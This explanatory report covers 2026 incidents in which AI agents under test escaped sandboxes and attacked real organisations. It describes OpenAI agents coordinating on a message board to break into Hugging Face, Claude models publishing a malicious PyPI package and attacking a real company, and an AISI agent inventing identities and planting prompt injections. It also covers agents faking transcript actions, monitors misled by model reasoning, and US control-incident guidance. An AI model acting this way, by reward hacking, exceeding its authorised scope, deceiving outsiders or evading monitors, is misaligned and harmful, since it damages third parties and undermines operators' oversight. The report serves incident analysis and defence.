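
1. A shared login let every agent write where the others could read. An agent that lacked a file asked the others for it.
2. The package store had unknown flaws and a connection to the internet. Agents with tasks they could not solve went looking outside for help.
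3. People had left Hugging Face credentials exposed in public. An agent that found some of them gave them to the other agents.
4. Hugging Face's data-processing software had flaws of its own. Agents used them to obtain the company's internal credentials, then tried those credentials on further systems.

An outsider planned every step of the Cline attack except one, which the model chose, whereas no outsider planned any part of the OpenAI incident. Fixing any of these weaknesses in time would have closed a route, but no agent had to take the routes that were open. For example, the shared login was meant for installing software, and an agent could have used it for that purpose for years without leaving anyone a note.

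METR reports that the ExploitGym prompt told the agents to use only the intended weakness in the target program and warned that other approaches would fail. Like Lemkin's code freeze, this rule was text in the model's input. The agents discussed it at length and put much of their effort into getting round it.

One weakness was material that the earlier agents had left in the store, since stopping an agent does not remove what it leaves behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found this material and used it to regain administrator rights.

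### Coordination among many agents

An agent had spent hours on a task and concluded that nobody could solve it in the intended way. At about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, it posted the first message on the main message board, a short note asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

The next morning a second agent arrived with the same task and much more computing time left. The first agent sent it a file of notes, and the second then sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Some recipients passed work on to others. Agents set up mailboxes and named "owners" for shared projects. They could ask each other to hold an action or veto it. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, several began signing their messages cryptographically so readers could check who sent them.

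METR concludes that the group achieved some results that a single agent probably could not have. This was partly because some agents risked their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. One agent hesitated to give up its large remaining budget for such an experiment, but after others urged it on, it reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

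The agents often coordinated poorly. They overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause, and one allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan before going ahead. By 13 July the group had still not found a general way to fool the test's scorer.

Agents also treated each other's messages as permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that considered running code on Hugging Face's systems, recognised that its task did not cover this, and paused. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one went ahead, calling the message an authorisation. No agent on the board had authority over Hugging Face's computers, so they could not have authorised this even collectively. Ash had made a similar mistake when it asked Shapira to approve the loss of Chris's email setup.

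The messages sometimes led an agent to hold back, too. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access and invited the others to object. Another vetoed the email as social engineering (tricking people into giving access), and the first agent dropped the idea. A few agents read the board, called the activity unethical and declined to join.

None of the agents tried to tell a person. METR searched all its transcripts and found between three and six cases in which an agent considered raising the alarm. Some of these agents wrote that it was not their task, or that they had no way to do it. It would take OpenAI little effort to give test agents a simple way to report a problem, but nothing in these transcripts shows that they would use it.

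### Reward hacking and persistence

OpenAI names cheating on the test as a primary driver of the incident. The technical term is reward hacking, which means scoring well by a route the designers did not intend. In an old example, a program that learned to play a boat-racing game got points for hitting targets along the course, so it circled the same targets and never finished the race.

Reward hacking comes from the way developers train these models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and a program scores each attempt. The training then adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, including any cheating that earned a high score.

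OpenAI found this kind of probing in the training behind the research model. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It got hold of the original, copied it and received a high score. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no function for this. The agent gained full control of the machine, used it to change the time and received a reward. In one training run that OpenAI reviewed, such probing became more common over time. The company says only that this may have contributed to the later behaviour, which is suitably cautious because the pattern was found after the event.

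The second part of OpenAI's explanation is that it had trained the research model to keep working on hard problems, and the agents rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task. Persistence helps when a task has a solution, but OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way.

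OpenAI also found that agents with more reasoning effort were more likely to use the board. This fits OpenAI's explanation, but an agent that works longer also has more time to find the board by chance. The concentration of board use on unsolved tasks is more convincing evidence.

Reward hacking does not easily explain why agents sacrificed their own tasks for others, since an agent that fails its task gets no score. OpenAI suggests that the habit of cooperating spread from exercises that trained agents to work together using an approved tool. This is plausible, and OpenAI did find agents improvising ways to communicate during training, but METR did not investigate this explanation.

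### What the agents were looking for

Hugging Face believed the agents came to steal the test's solutions, according to its timeline, which Schneier on Security quotes. METR found a somewhat different aim. Many of the agents had already obtained correct flags by a shortcut, but from reading a paper about ExploitGym, they expected the scorer to also check how they had found them. They mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could get a cheated answer past it.

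Hugging Face had to infer the intruders' motive from their actions, but METR could read the agents' reasoning. METR had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. Ninety-seven showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or records were for about 30. The exact split is unreliable because the two aims overlap and METR did not check the classifications carefully.

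That reasoning is better evidence than the "confession" Lemkin got from Replit's agent, because the model wrote it before acting. It may still leave out part of what led to an action. One agent noted that attacking outside systems was beyond its task and then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This shows at least that the model had stated the objection before it went ahead.

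The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how an agent had found its flag, so agents with a correct flag could have just submitted it, and the break-in did nothing for their scores. The attack would have been hard to predict from what the agents stood to gain alone, because it depended on a false belief they had taken from a research paper.

### What METR could examine

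Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of computing credits from OpenAI. METR acknowledges that it wanted companies to remain willing to invite such inquiries and that this influenced what it wrote and redacted, but it stands by its conclusions.

OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, one of which METR added at OpenAI's request. METR focused on 7 to 13 July. It did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked, or how OpenAI's staff responded. It also could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident.

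METR's data became more complete during the inquiry. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. By the third visit METR had about 1,300, which it estimates covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board. The agents had also altered parts of the record by faking actions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the faked actions METR found were small tests, but it can't rule out better-hidden ones.

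Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for three people to read in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that METR sometimes noticed only much later, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR caught none of them lying but is not confident that it would have noticed if they had. The broad findings are fairly reliable, because the messages survive and OpenAI's separate report describes the same sequence of events, but the more detailed claims about motives and teamwork are less certain.

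### Three explanations

OpenAI treats the incident as a failure of both alignment and security. The models pursued a goal OpenAI had not given them, and its safeguards did not contain them. Other explanations emphasize the staff's response to the early warnings or the isolation of the test machines. These explanations are compatible, and doing better in any one of the three areas might have protected Hugging Face, but they lead to different priorities for preventing the next incident.

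The case for blaming the response is based on what responders knew on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. They knew that test agents were exchanging messages and using the package store to reach other machines, and they could have stopped the run until somebody understood why. OpenAI accepts that weaknesses in its response contributed and that it should have acted sooner on some early signals.

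However, OpenAI stopped the tests on 5 July and restarted them two days later. Stopping on 27 June might have ended the same way, with a repaired store and a new set of agents. A longer pause would have helped only if someone had used it to investigate why the agents were attacking the store.

OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced, in which a program reads the models' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is probably true of this incident, but the company had improved its monitors with hindsight. The alert on 27 June worked, but an alert also has to lead to a decision. OpenAI's new rule may therefore matter more than the monitor. Under this rule, staff must pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

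Researchers who study computer viruses have long kept them on machines with no connection to anything valuable. OpenAI instead tested hacking agents on machines connected to a shared service that could reach the internet. If those machines had been truly cut off, the agents could not have reached Hugging Face, whatever they tried to do.

OpenAI had a reason to connect agents to the store, since they need software packages to do their work, and nobody knew about the store's flaws. The decision is harder to defend after 5 July, when the company knew that agents had taken control of the store but still connected new agents to a rebuilt version. OpenAI has since removed the store from this environment and barred high-risk test runs from reaching the internet even indirectly, which suggests that the connection was not necessary.

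Isolation would have protected Hugging Face, but it would not have changed the agents' behaviour. Customers also want agents that can use the internet, and those agents can't be isolated in this way. Bad isolation alone is also a weak explanation for the message board's return a day after the restart. The flaws made its return possible, but agents had to look for them again.

Controlled experiments could show how much each factor mattered. One would keep the same flawed sandbox, with harmless copies of the outside services, and change only the model or its instructions. OpenAI has done something similar, and reports that attempts to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when a model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. This suggests that the missing safeguards mattered a great deal. However, OpenAI does not name the model it tested, and a hundredfold drop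 may not be enough when a company launches tens of thousands of agents, since a single agent found the 14 credentials and shared them with the rest.

A second experiment would put the research model in OpenAI's new sandboxes and count both its attempts to escape and its successes. Many attempts and no successes would mean that better isolation had stopped the escapes but not the model's tendency to try. If the model stopped trying once the impossible tasks were removed, the broken test would be more to blame.

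Judging OpenAI's response requires records that only OpenAI holds, such as those showing what the on-call staff knew on 27 June, whom they told, and who had the authority to stop the run. OpenAI could also show the June alerts to experienced responders who do not know what happened next and see how many would have stopped the test. METR's inquiry covered none of this, and OpenAI was still reviewing its response when it published its report in August.

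## Tests and training runs of 2026 that reached outside organisations

After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its test agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own hacking tests for similar cases. It found four, the earliest from January, in which its agents had got into the systems of organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. A configuration error had left the test machines connected to the internet, so the agents hadn't needed to break out of a sandbox first.

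### A test with an open connection

The tests were capture-the-flag challenges, which set a task like ExploitGym's inside a made-up scenario. An outside company, Irregular, built the ones that went wrong. The prompt described the model's environment as a simulation with no internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular left the model with internet access, and neither company knew.

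The prompt set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. Anthropic's models had no written rule against unintended methods, unlike OpenAI's agents, which had broken one. Both companies' models ran without the usual hacking filters.

### What each model did

In one scenario, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company, found the real one online and attacked it in four runs. It took passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's live data. Anthropic reported in a fuller assessment in September that the model also deleted records. In all four runs, the model recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, but mistook it for part of the exercise and carried on.

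Claude Mythos 5 went to much more trouble.

1. It read a document in which a fictional company told its staff to install a Python package that did not exist.
2. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public site from which most programmers install Python software, and wait for the company to install it.
3. PyPI required an email address, and the email providers it tried wanted a phone number. The model looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one, failed, and eventually found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked.
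4. It published the package. Fifteen outside systems installed it before PyPI removed it, about an hour later.
5. One of those systems belonged to a security company and sent back its credentials, which the model used to enter the company's live database.

Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security firms that install new packages to check them for malware, but anyone could have installed this one. Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It later concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the calendar showed 2026.

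The third model, which Anthropic uses only for internal research, worked on its assigned target until the test software shut it down after 24 hours. The model then tested whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that this was a sealed replica. It scanned about 9,000 addresses, mistook some real machines for other contestants' targets, and broke into them with basic methods such as SQL injection. More than 1,200 actions into the run, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

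In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely than the others.

### From a configuration error to an intrusion

The open connection led to intrusions only because of how the models acted. For example, they treated a company with the right name as the target, or a missing phone number as an obstacle to work around. An ordinary test program on the same machines would have sent its requests to the addresses in its code, received an error when the target was down, and stopped. Properly isolated machines would almost certainly have prevented all four incidents, as Anthropic believes.

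In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, on the grounds that the models had treated real systems as part of a simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have relied only on what the models said to make such strong claims about what they believed. It now sees two forms of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, in which a model keeps trying to solve its task even when this could cause harm.

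The change of view came largely from experiments on the Mythos 5 transcript. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model the results it had received during the incident, one at a time and without the history. The copies classified 79% of these results as signs of a real system. During the incident, about 1% of the model's actions had included a clear statement that the system was real.

The researchers also replayed the moment before the model chose the PyPI plan, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead with the plan stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route.

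In replays, Mythos 5 stopped at once 90% of the time when its input ended with a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the model had taken three more turns after the reminder, it stopped at once only 40% of the time. An operator's instruction can evidently become less effective as the agent takes more actions after it, which is a serious problem for runs like these, which lasted 10 to 34 hours. The replays may exaggerate the effect, because each one starts from a record in which the model is already misbehaving.

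When researchers replayed the research model's run from the point where it recognised the company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. Its original decision to stop is therefore less reassuring than it looked in July, when Anthropic noted that its most recent model had behaved best. The model might still have stopped later, since a small chance of stopping at each step adds up over a long run. But Anthropic doesn't know whether those chances are independent, and if they are not, the attack could have continued indefinitely.

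A simpler change had a much larger effect. The researchers rewrote the instructions to let the model end the task with a command, without penalty, if it judged that the test was broken. The model then gave up every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone. Anthropic now also asks testers to confirm that each challenge can be solved and to phrase limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A description that turns out to be false, as this one did, gives the agent no guidance on what it may do.

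### Did training cause it?

Anthropic ran a controlled experiment that could test OpenAI's explanation, reward hacking. It trained an Opus-class model on 80 exercises that other models had cheated on or reviewers had found easy to cheat on. It then placed this model and its ordinary models in a simplified copy of the Hugging Face incident, with an unsolvable task, a flawed package store and a message board. The model trained on the exercises attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while the eight ordinary models never did.

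This is good evidence that training which rewards cheating can produce such attacks. It doesn't explain the behaviour of Mythos 5, which was among the eight. Anthropic found no single cause in Mythos 5's training for the bias in its reasoning. In another simulation, modelled on its own incident, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did harm only after stating that the environment was fake, which was true, so these percentages are weak evidence of what they would do to a real company.

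Anthropic was investigating its own models and used other models to grade much of the material. It has agreed to an independent inquiry by METR, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. Unlike Anthropic, it had deliberately connected its test agents to the internet so they could download tools, and it had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. From 25 to 28 July 2026, some of the agents used the connection against real people and organisations.

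AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions that went beyond the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious sequence, one Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. The agent also sent people files containing harmful code and planted instructions for other people's coding agents to find, a form of prompt injection.

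AISI knows of no resulting harm, though it says some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances. For example, one member of the public was suspicious of the agent's code and opened it on an isolated machine. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on someone being alert, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped the agent.

In some runs, agents went outside the test because a faulty prompt had led them to conclude that they could not solve the task otherwise. But agents also did so in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI had not told the agents not to deceive outsiders, since it thought models whose developers had trained them to behave well would not need that instruction.

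Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* stresses that the agents never broke out of their sandboxes. The case therefore differs from OpenAI's in terms of security. It is similar as a loss of control over decisions, because AISI had given the agents internet access but had not authorised them to deceive strangers.

### Why 10 in 122 is not a failure rate

Ten of the 122 runs, or about 8%, went this way. The rate in commercial use is unlikely to be this high, because customers don't get these models with the filters off, and few of them ask an agent to break into a network that it believes it cannot enter by permitted means.

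The figure isn't a stable rate even for this test, because a different mix of models would have produced a different total. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their combined 44. The runs also weren't independent, since one agent left public offers of collaboration, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used.

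Anthropic's figures point to a far lower rate. Its July review covered 141,006 runs in which the model could have reached the internet, and six, or about one in 23,500, led to an intrusion. The two organisations' figures are not directly comparable, because most of Anthropic's other runs may never have come near a real organisation, and Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, while AISI counted failed attempts. Neither figure measures how often an agent that is stuck and has a way out produces a bad outcome, which is what an operator would most like to know.

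In July Anthropic reported three incidents in six runs, counting four runs that attacked the same company as one incident. The January case brought the total to four incidents in seven runs. The July search had missed it because an AI agent chose which transcripts to examine and overlooked a set from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, had a model review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as severe.

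Meta and Google have also acknowledged incidents of this kind with their models, according to DT Next's *How OpenAI’s Rogue AI Agents Tried to Trick a Robot Detector*. The publicly known incidents involving OpenAI's agents far exceed those at the other companies.

### Counting what companies choose to publish

Counts based on public posts, such as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's figure of 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day, leave out failures that nobody noticed or wrote about. The Pilates booking became public through a news report, which Australia's cyber security agency cites in a warning about agents that take shortcuts (ASD, 2026). Nobody publishes how many bookings agents make without incident.

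Company disclosures are uneven too. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents, of which 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic had published more of the details that METR needed, so these counts do not measure how often each company's models misbehave. A list like this can make a company look worse because it discloses more.

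OpenAI initially did not disclose at least one large case. From mid-May, its agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, which they used as a message board. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that the company said it had not disclosed the case because it resembled others it had already shared. Withholding the case does not help the forum's owners and makes any count of public incidents too low, though the similarity might be a fair reason to leave out another technical explanation.

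The blogger thezvi, in *What Also Happened*, quotes OpenAI as saying it has notified dozens of outside parties. He also cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are together examining tens of thousands of security incidents. Many of these incidents may be minor, since OpenAI's review includes agents that spammed websites. OpenAI expects the review and the notifications to take months.

### Ordinary research tasks

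Most of the agents described so far had been told to hack something, but some of OpenAI's agents reached outside systems while looking up information. Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* describes cases of very different seriousness at three US government bodies.

At the Securities and Exchange Commission, agents read public information in unexpected ways, and OpenAI found no sign that they had compromised anything. At the Census Bureau, an agent used a developer's credentials it had found online to get data that was already public. Another agent tried to hack a Department of Education website and failed. Transluce, a research group, found evidence that this agent came from OpenAI, and OpenAI was still investigating.

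According to Transluce, agents often began with an ordinary research question and escalated when the usual methods failed. PocketOS's agent also escalated when it met a login that didn't match. Escalation seems to depend more on the obstacle than on the subject of the task, although these are a few known cases from a very large number of runs.

### Months without an alarm

OpenAI's agents also got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the agents got in.

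Anthropic had a comparable delay in a case that involved no break-in. On 18 July, an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description. It had been inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms, according to a company report quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The police website flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached a detective.

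Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the agent sent it. The company told the police on 7 October, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports. The police called the delay unacceptable.

The table compares how long these events went unseen. Where a company gave only a month, it shows the shortest and longest possible gap.

| Event | When it happened | When the developer or tester noticed | Days unseen | When outsiders were told |
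|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute's test runs | 25–28 July | 28 July | up to 3 | by 4 August |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 44–74 | 10 September |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 72 | 7 October |
| Earliest of Anthropic's three July cases | April | 24 July | 85–114 | from 27 July |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | 182–242 | by September |

The list includes only events that somebody eventually found, so the typical delay before discovery may be longer than it shows. It also separates the time taken to discover an event from the time a company then takes to report it. Anthropic contacted the companies in its July cases within three days of finding the intrusions, whereas OpenAI took at least ten days to tell the Australian government. Companies can shorten the reporting delay without any new technology.

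The first delay is harder to shorten. Security tools mostly look for crashes, rejected logins, unusual traffic and other signs of trouble. An agent that uses a working login, an open page or a public form may cause none of these. For example, the Census Bureau's system received a request with a developer's valid credentials, and the police website received a tip through its tip form. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the intrusions into their systems either.

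The developer, too, may see nothing wrong, because the model responds, the tools return results and the run ends normally. The action is wrong only because nobody authorised it. To notice this, somebody has to read the agent's work and compare it with the purpose of the task. Anthropic had generally done this only for a sample of its test transcripts, after the runs were over.

Automated monitors can repeat an agent's mistakes. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it treated as true the model's repeated, mistaken statements that it was in a simulation. With the model's reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. OpenAI's new monitoring also reads the models' reasoning, so this result is a reason to have a second monitor that sees only the actions.

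AISI discovered its incident quickly because the agent sent data through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and this set off a general security alert. Staff began reading the agent's work within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour. If the agent had used an ordinary connection, AISI might have learned of the agent's invented identities from the people they were meant to deceive.

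### Scripts that an agent wrote but never ran

On 18 November 2026 OpenAI disclosed a near miss in which an agent wrote scripts to copy email out of a system but never ran them. The US guidance of October also covers near misses.

OpenAI suspects that training against prompt injection was the cause. This training exposes a model to attacks, which commonly aim to steal private data, so that it learns to resist them. The model may have learned how to carry out a theft as well as how to refuse one. OpenAI could test this by training two otherwise identical models, one with this training and one without, and comparing how often each writes such scripts. The answer matters beyond this model because developers rely on this training to protect agents from strangers' instructions.

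The evidence was in what the agent had written. The scripts never sent any email, so a tool that watched only outgoing traffic would have found nothing.

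## The United States guidance of October 2026: an incident with no attacker

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published definitions that cover near misses as well as full incidents: the standards body NIST (National Institute of Standards and Technology), the intelligence agency NSA (National Security Agency) and the cyber defence agency CISA (Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency). An agent that writes scripts to copy private email but never runs them is one such near miss. It does not fit the usual categories of computer security because there is no intruder and no damage.

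NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "AI" because a recent executive order requires the term in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The term does not imply that the agents have superhuman abilities.

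### The definition, phrase by phrase

A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise a limit their operator set. The limit may be any explicit or implicit policy, control or security measure that defines the scope of the task or ensures human oversight. The incident can happen while a company develops, tests or uses the agent, and it need not affect anyone outside the company. By this definition, OpenAI's agents had caused a control incident by 26 June, when they gained administrator rights over the package store. They broke into Hugging Face two weeks later.

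"Significant" is the vaguest word in the definition. The agencies say severity depends on factors such as what the agent did and how much it affected internal or external systems, but they set no threshold and leave a scoring system to future work. For now, they ask each company to write its own criteria. A cleanup agent that deletes the payroll folders has clearly done something significant, but two companies could reasonably disagree about an agent that only opens one payroll file. Their incident counts would then not be comparable.

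An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversarial source directed the agent to take it. Crane had given his agent a legitimate task, for example, but nobody had told it to delete a storage volume. In a footnote, the agencies count actions as instructed if they result from prompt injection or from a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour deliberately planted in a model. An agent under attack could still do something uninstructed if it went further than the attacker asked. In *Agents of Chaos*, a tester's "constitution" contained instructions for Ash to manipulate other agents, but Ash sent Jarvis the link without being told to.

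Explicit limits include written rules and blocked network addresses, while implicit limits are those the operator relied on without stating them. The UK AI Security Institute had given its test agents no instruction against deceiving strangers, so a definition restricted to explicit limits might have left out the agent that invented several identities. But with implicit limits, someone has to work out afterwards what the operator meant, and an operator that wants a clean record could deny intending a limit. The agencies reduce this problem by asking operators to state each task's scope and restrictions in the agent's instructions.

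An agent can also undermine human oversight while doing the job it was given. For example, a cleanup agent might delete only useless folders but first switch off the program that asks a person to approve each deletion. The operator gets the right result, but the agent has removed people's chance to stop a mistaken deletion.

Unlike a decision-making loss of control, a control incident includes actions that the operator stopped within seconds and excludes actions that an attacker directed.

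The agencies define a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The email scripts that OpenAI disclosed in November fit this definition well. Read literally, it could also cover many routine runs in which an agent had more access than it needed, so companies will probably want a narrower rule for what their staff must report.

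### The AI system as the source

NIST already used a definition of a cybersecurity incident from US law, which covers events that endanger information or a computer system without lawful authority, as well as violations of laws and security policies. The agencies explain that a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident, whereas an AI system is the source of a control incident. The Hugging Face break-in was both kinds of incident, with OpenAI's agents as the source and Hugging Face's systems as the target.

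A control incident need not involve hacking. The agencies' examples include agents that operate machinery, contact outsiders or make payments without authorisation. Suppose an agent that pays a firm's suppliers uses its valid login to pay a year's rent in advance because the landlord offers a discount. Nobody has broken in and no data is missing, so a security team might see nothing to investigate, even if the firm can no longer pay its staff. The false tip that Anthropic's agent sent to the Philadelphia police is a real example of unauthorised contact with an outsider.

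The two categories can overlap. The legal definition of a cybersecurity incident includes violations of "acceptable use policies", so an agent that breaks its operator's rules may cause both kinds of incident. The distinction is most useful for helping responders decide where to look. In an ordinary break-in, they search for an intruder and lock them out, but in a control incident they also have to examine their own agent, its instructions and any other agents that run on the same model.

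The idea of an AI incident without an attacker is older than the guidance. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that serves US intelligence agencies, presented a scheme from 2021 that separated deliberate attacks from unintentional failures, including "unauthorized decisions". In May 2026, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, a set of slides by a NIST computer scientist (Nelson, 2026), still described AI as the "victim or target" in the incidents that fitted the working definition. Five months later, the guidance included a separate definition for incidents that an AI system causes.

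### Four cases under the definition

| Case | Control incident? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | No | Fixed code chose the trades, and no AI agent was involved |
| Replit, 2025 | Probably | The agent deleted live data during a code freeze, with no attacker involved |
| Cline, 2026 | No | A stranger's text told the agent to install the software |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Yes | Agents left their sandbox and broke the test's rules without being told to |

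In the Replit case, it is unclear who the operator was. Replit ran the agent, while Lemkin was a customer who typed his freeze into a chat. If only Replit counts as the operator, the freeze may not have been an operator's limit. The deletion probably qualifies anyway, because Replit's chief executive said it should never have been possible, which suggests an implicit limit.

Leaving out Cline is odd, because the case would have been a control incident if the sorting agent had installed the same malicious program after misreading an honest problem report. The command, the damage and the best precaution would have been the same.

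The Hugging Face case is clear as a whole, but some of the individual actions are harder to classify. One agent ran code on Hugging Face's systems after another agent posted "GO". The agent that directed it was neither its operator nor obviously an adversary. The words "one or more" in the definition allow investigators to treat the agents as a group, and nobody outside the group had directed them. If investigators had to judge each agent separately, an uninstructed action could count as instructed just because another agent had sent a message calling for it.

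### The ten practices

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls. 2. Prepare the organisation and its staff. |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Test and protect the monitors. |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Reduce and shut down unwanted activity. |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before a restart. |
| Report | 8. Work with affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Inform the public. |

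Much of this is ordinary incident response, such as limiting access, running drills, replacing exposed passwords and keeping logs. The rest differs because a company has to treat its own software as a possible intruder.

The agencies tell operators to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Security teams usually start with the flaws that outsiders can reach, so a flaw in an internal package store may go unfixed for months. This order of priority is unsafe when thousands of agents use the store every day. The agencies also recommend using each computing environment only once where possible, which would have made it harder for OpenAI's agents to leave notes for later agents.

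The guidance singles out two ways an agent might continue after its operator has stopped it, since stopping the original agent would not stop a copy. The agent could copy the model's weights (the numbers that store what the model has learned) or find somewhere to run the model without monitoring.

Monitoring also has to allow for interference by the agent. According to the National Law Review, the agencies want operators to keep agents away from the monitors and their logs, and to treat an agent's output as a possible attack on the monitor that reads it. Operators can also plant "canaries", such as a fake password, that trigger an alert if an agent oversteps its boundaries and uses them. Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* adds that the monitoring models should ideally come from different families so that they can check one another.

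The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that operators should have a policy for shutting an agent down if its monitor breaks down or the agent tampers with it. An online shop would usually keep selling if its logging failed for ten minutes, but an agent could do a great deal in that time, and the operator might have no record of it. The rule covers only failures that somebody notices, and Anthropic's monitor was running normally when it flagged almost none of Mythos 5's actions.

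After an incident, the agencies want operators to pause similar agents as well as the one that misbehaved. They also recommend that people verify the key facts and that models from a different family cross-check the analysis. METR did not meet the last standard when it investigated the Hugging Face attack, because it had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, do most of the reading.

Before restarting, operators should confirm that the monitors, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work. They should also check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions, and record what risk remains. A replay tests the route an agent took last time, so it might not have kept OpenAI's agents off the internet after the July restart, because they found another route. The test is a reasonable minimum requirement, but passing it doesn't prove that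 an agent is contained.

For incidents during training, the agencies add a precaution they call "training-safe recovery". Developers should avoid repairs that reinforce the bad behaviour or make it harder to detect. For example, if a developer rewards a model whenever its monitor flags nothing, the model may stop misbehaving, or it may learn to misbehave in ways the monitor misses, and the developer's charts would look equally good in both cases.

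### Objections to the guidance

The most important objection during an emergency is that nobody yet knows why the agent acted. An expert at BeyondTrust, which sells identity security, argues that responders can see which account acted and what it did, but usually can't tell whether the agent was following a hidden instruction. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* relays the argument from an article that BeyondTrust sponsored.

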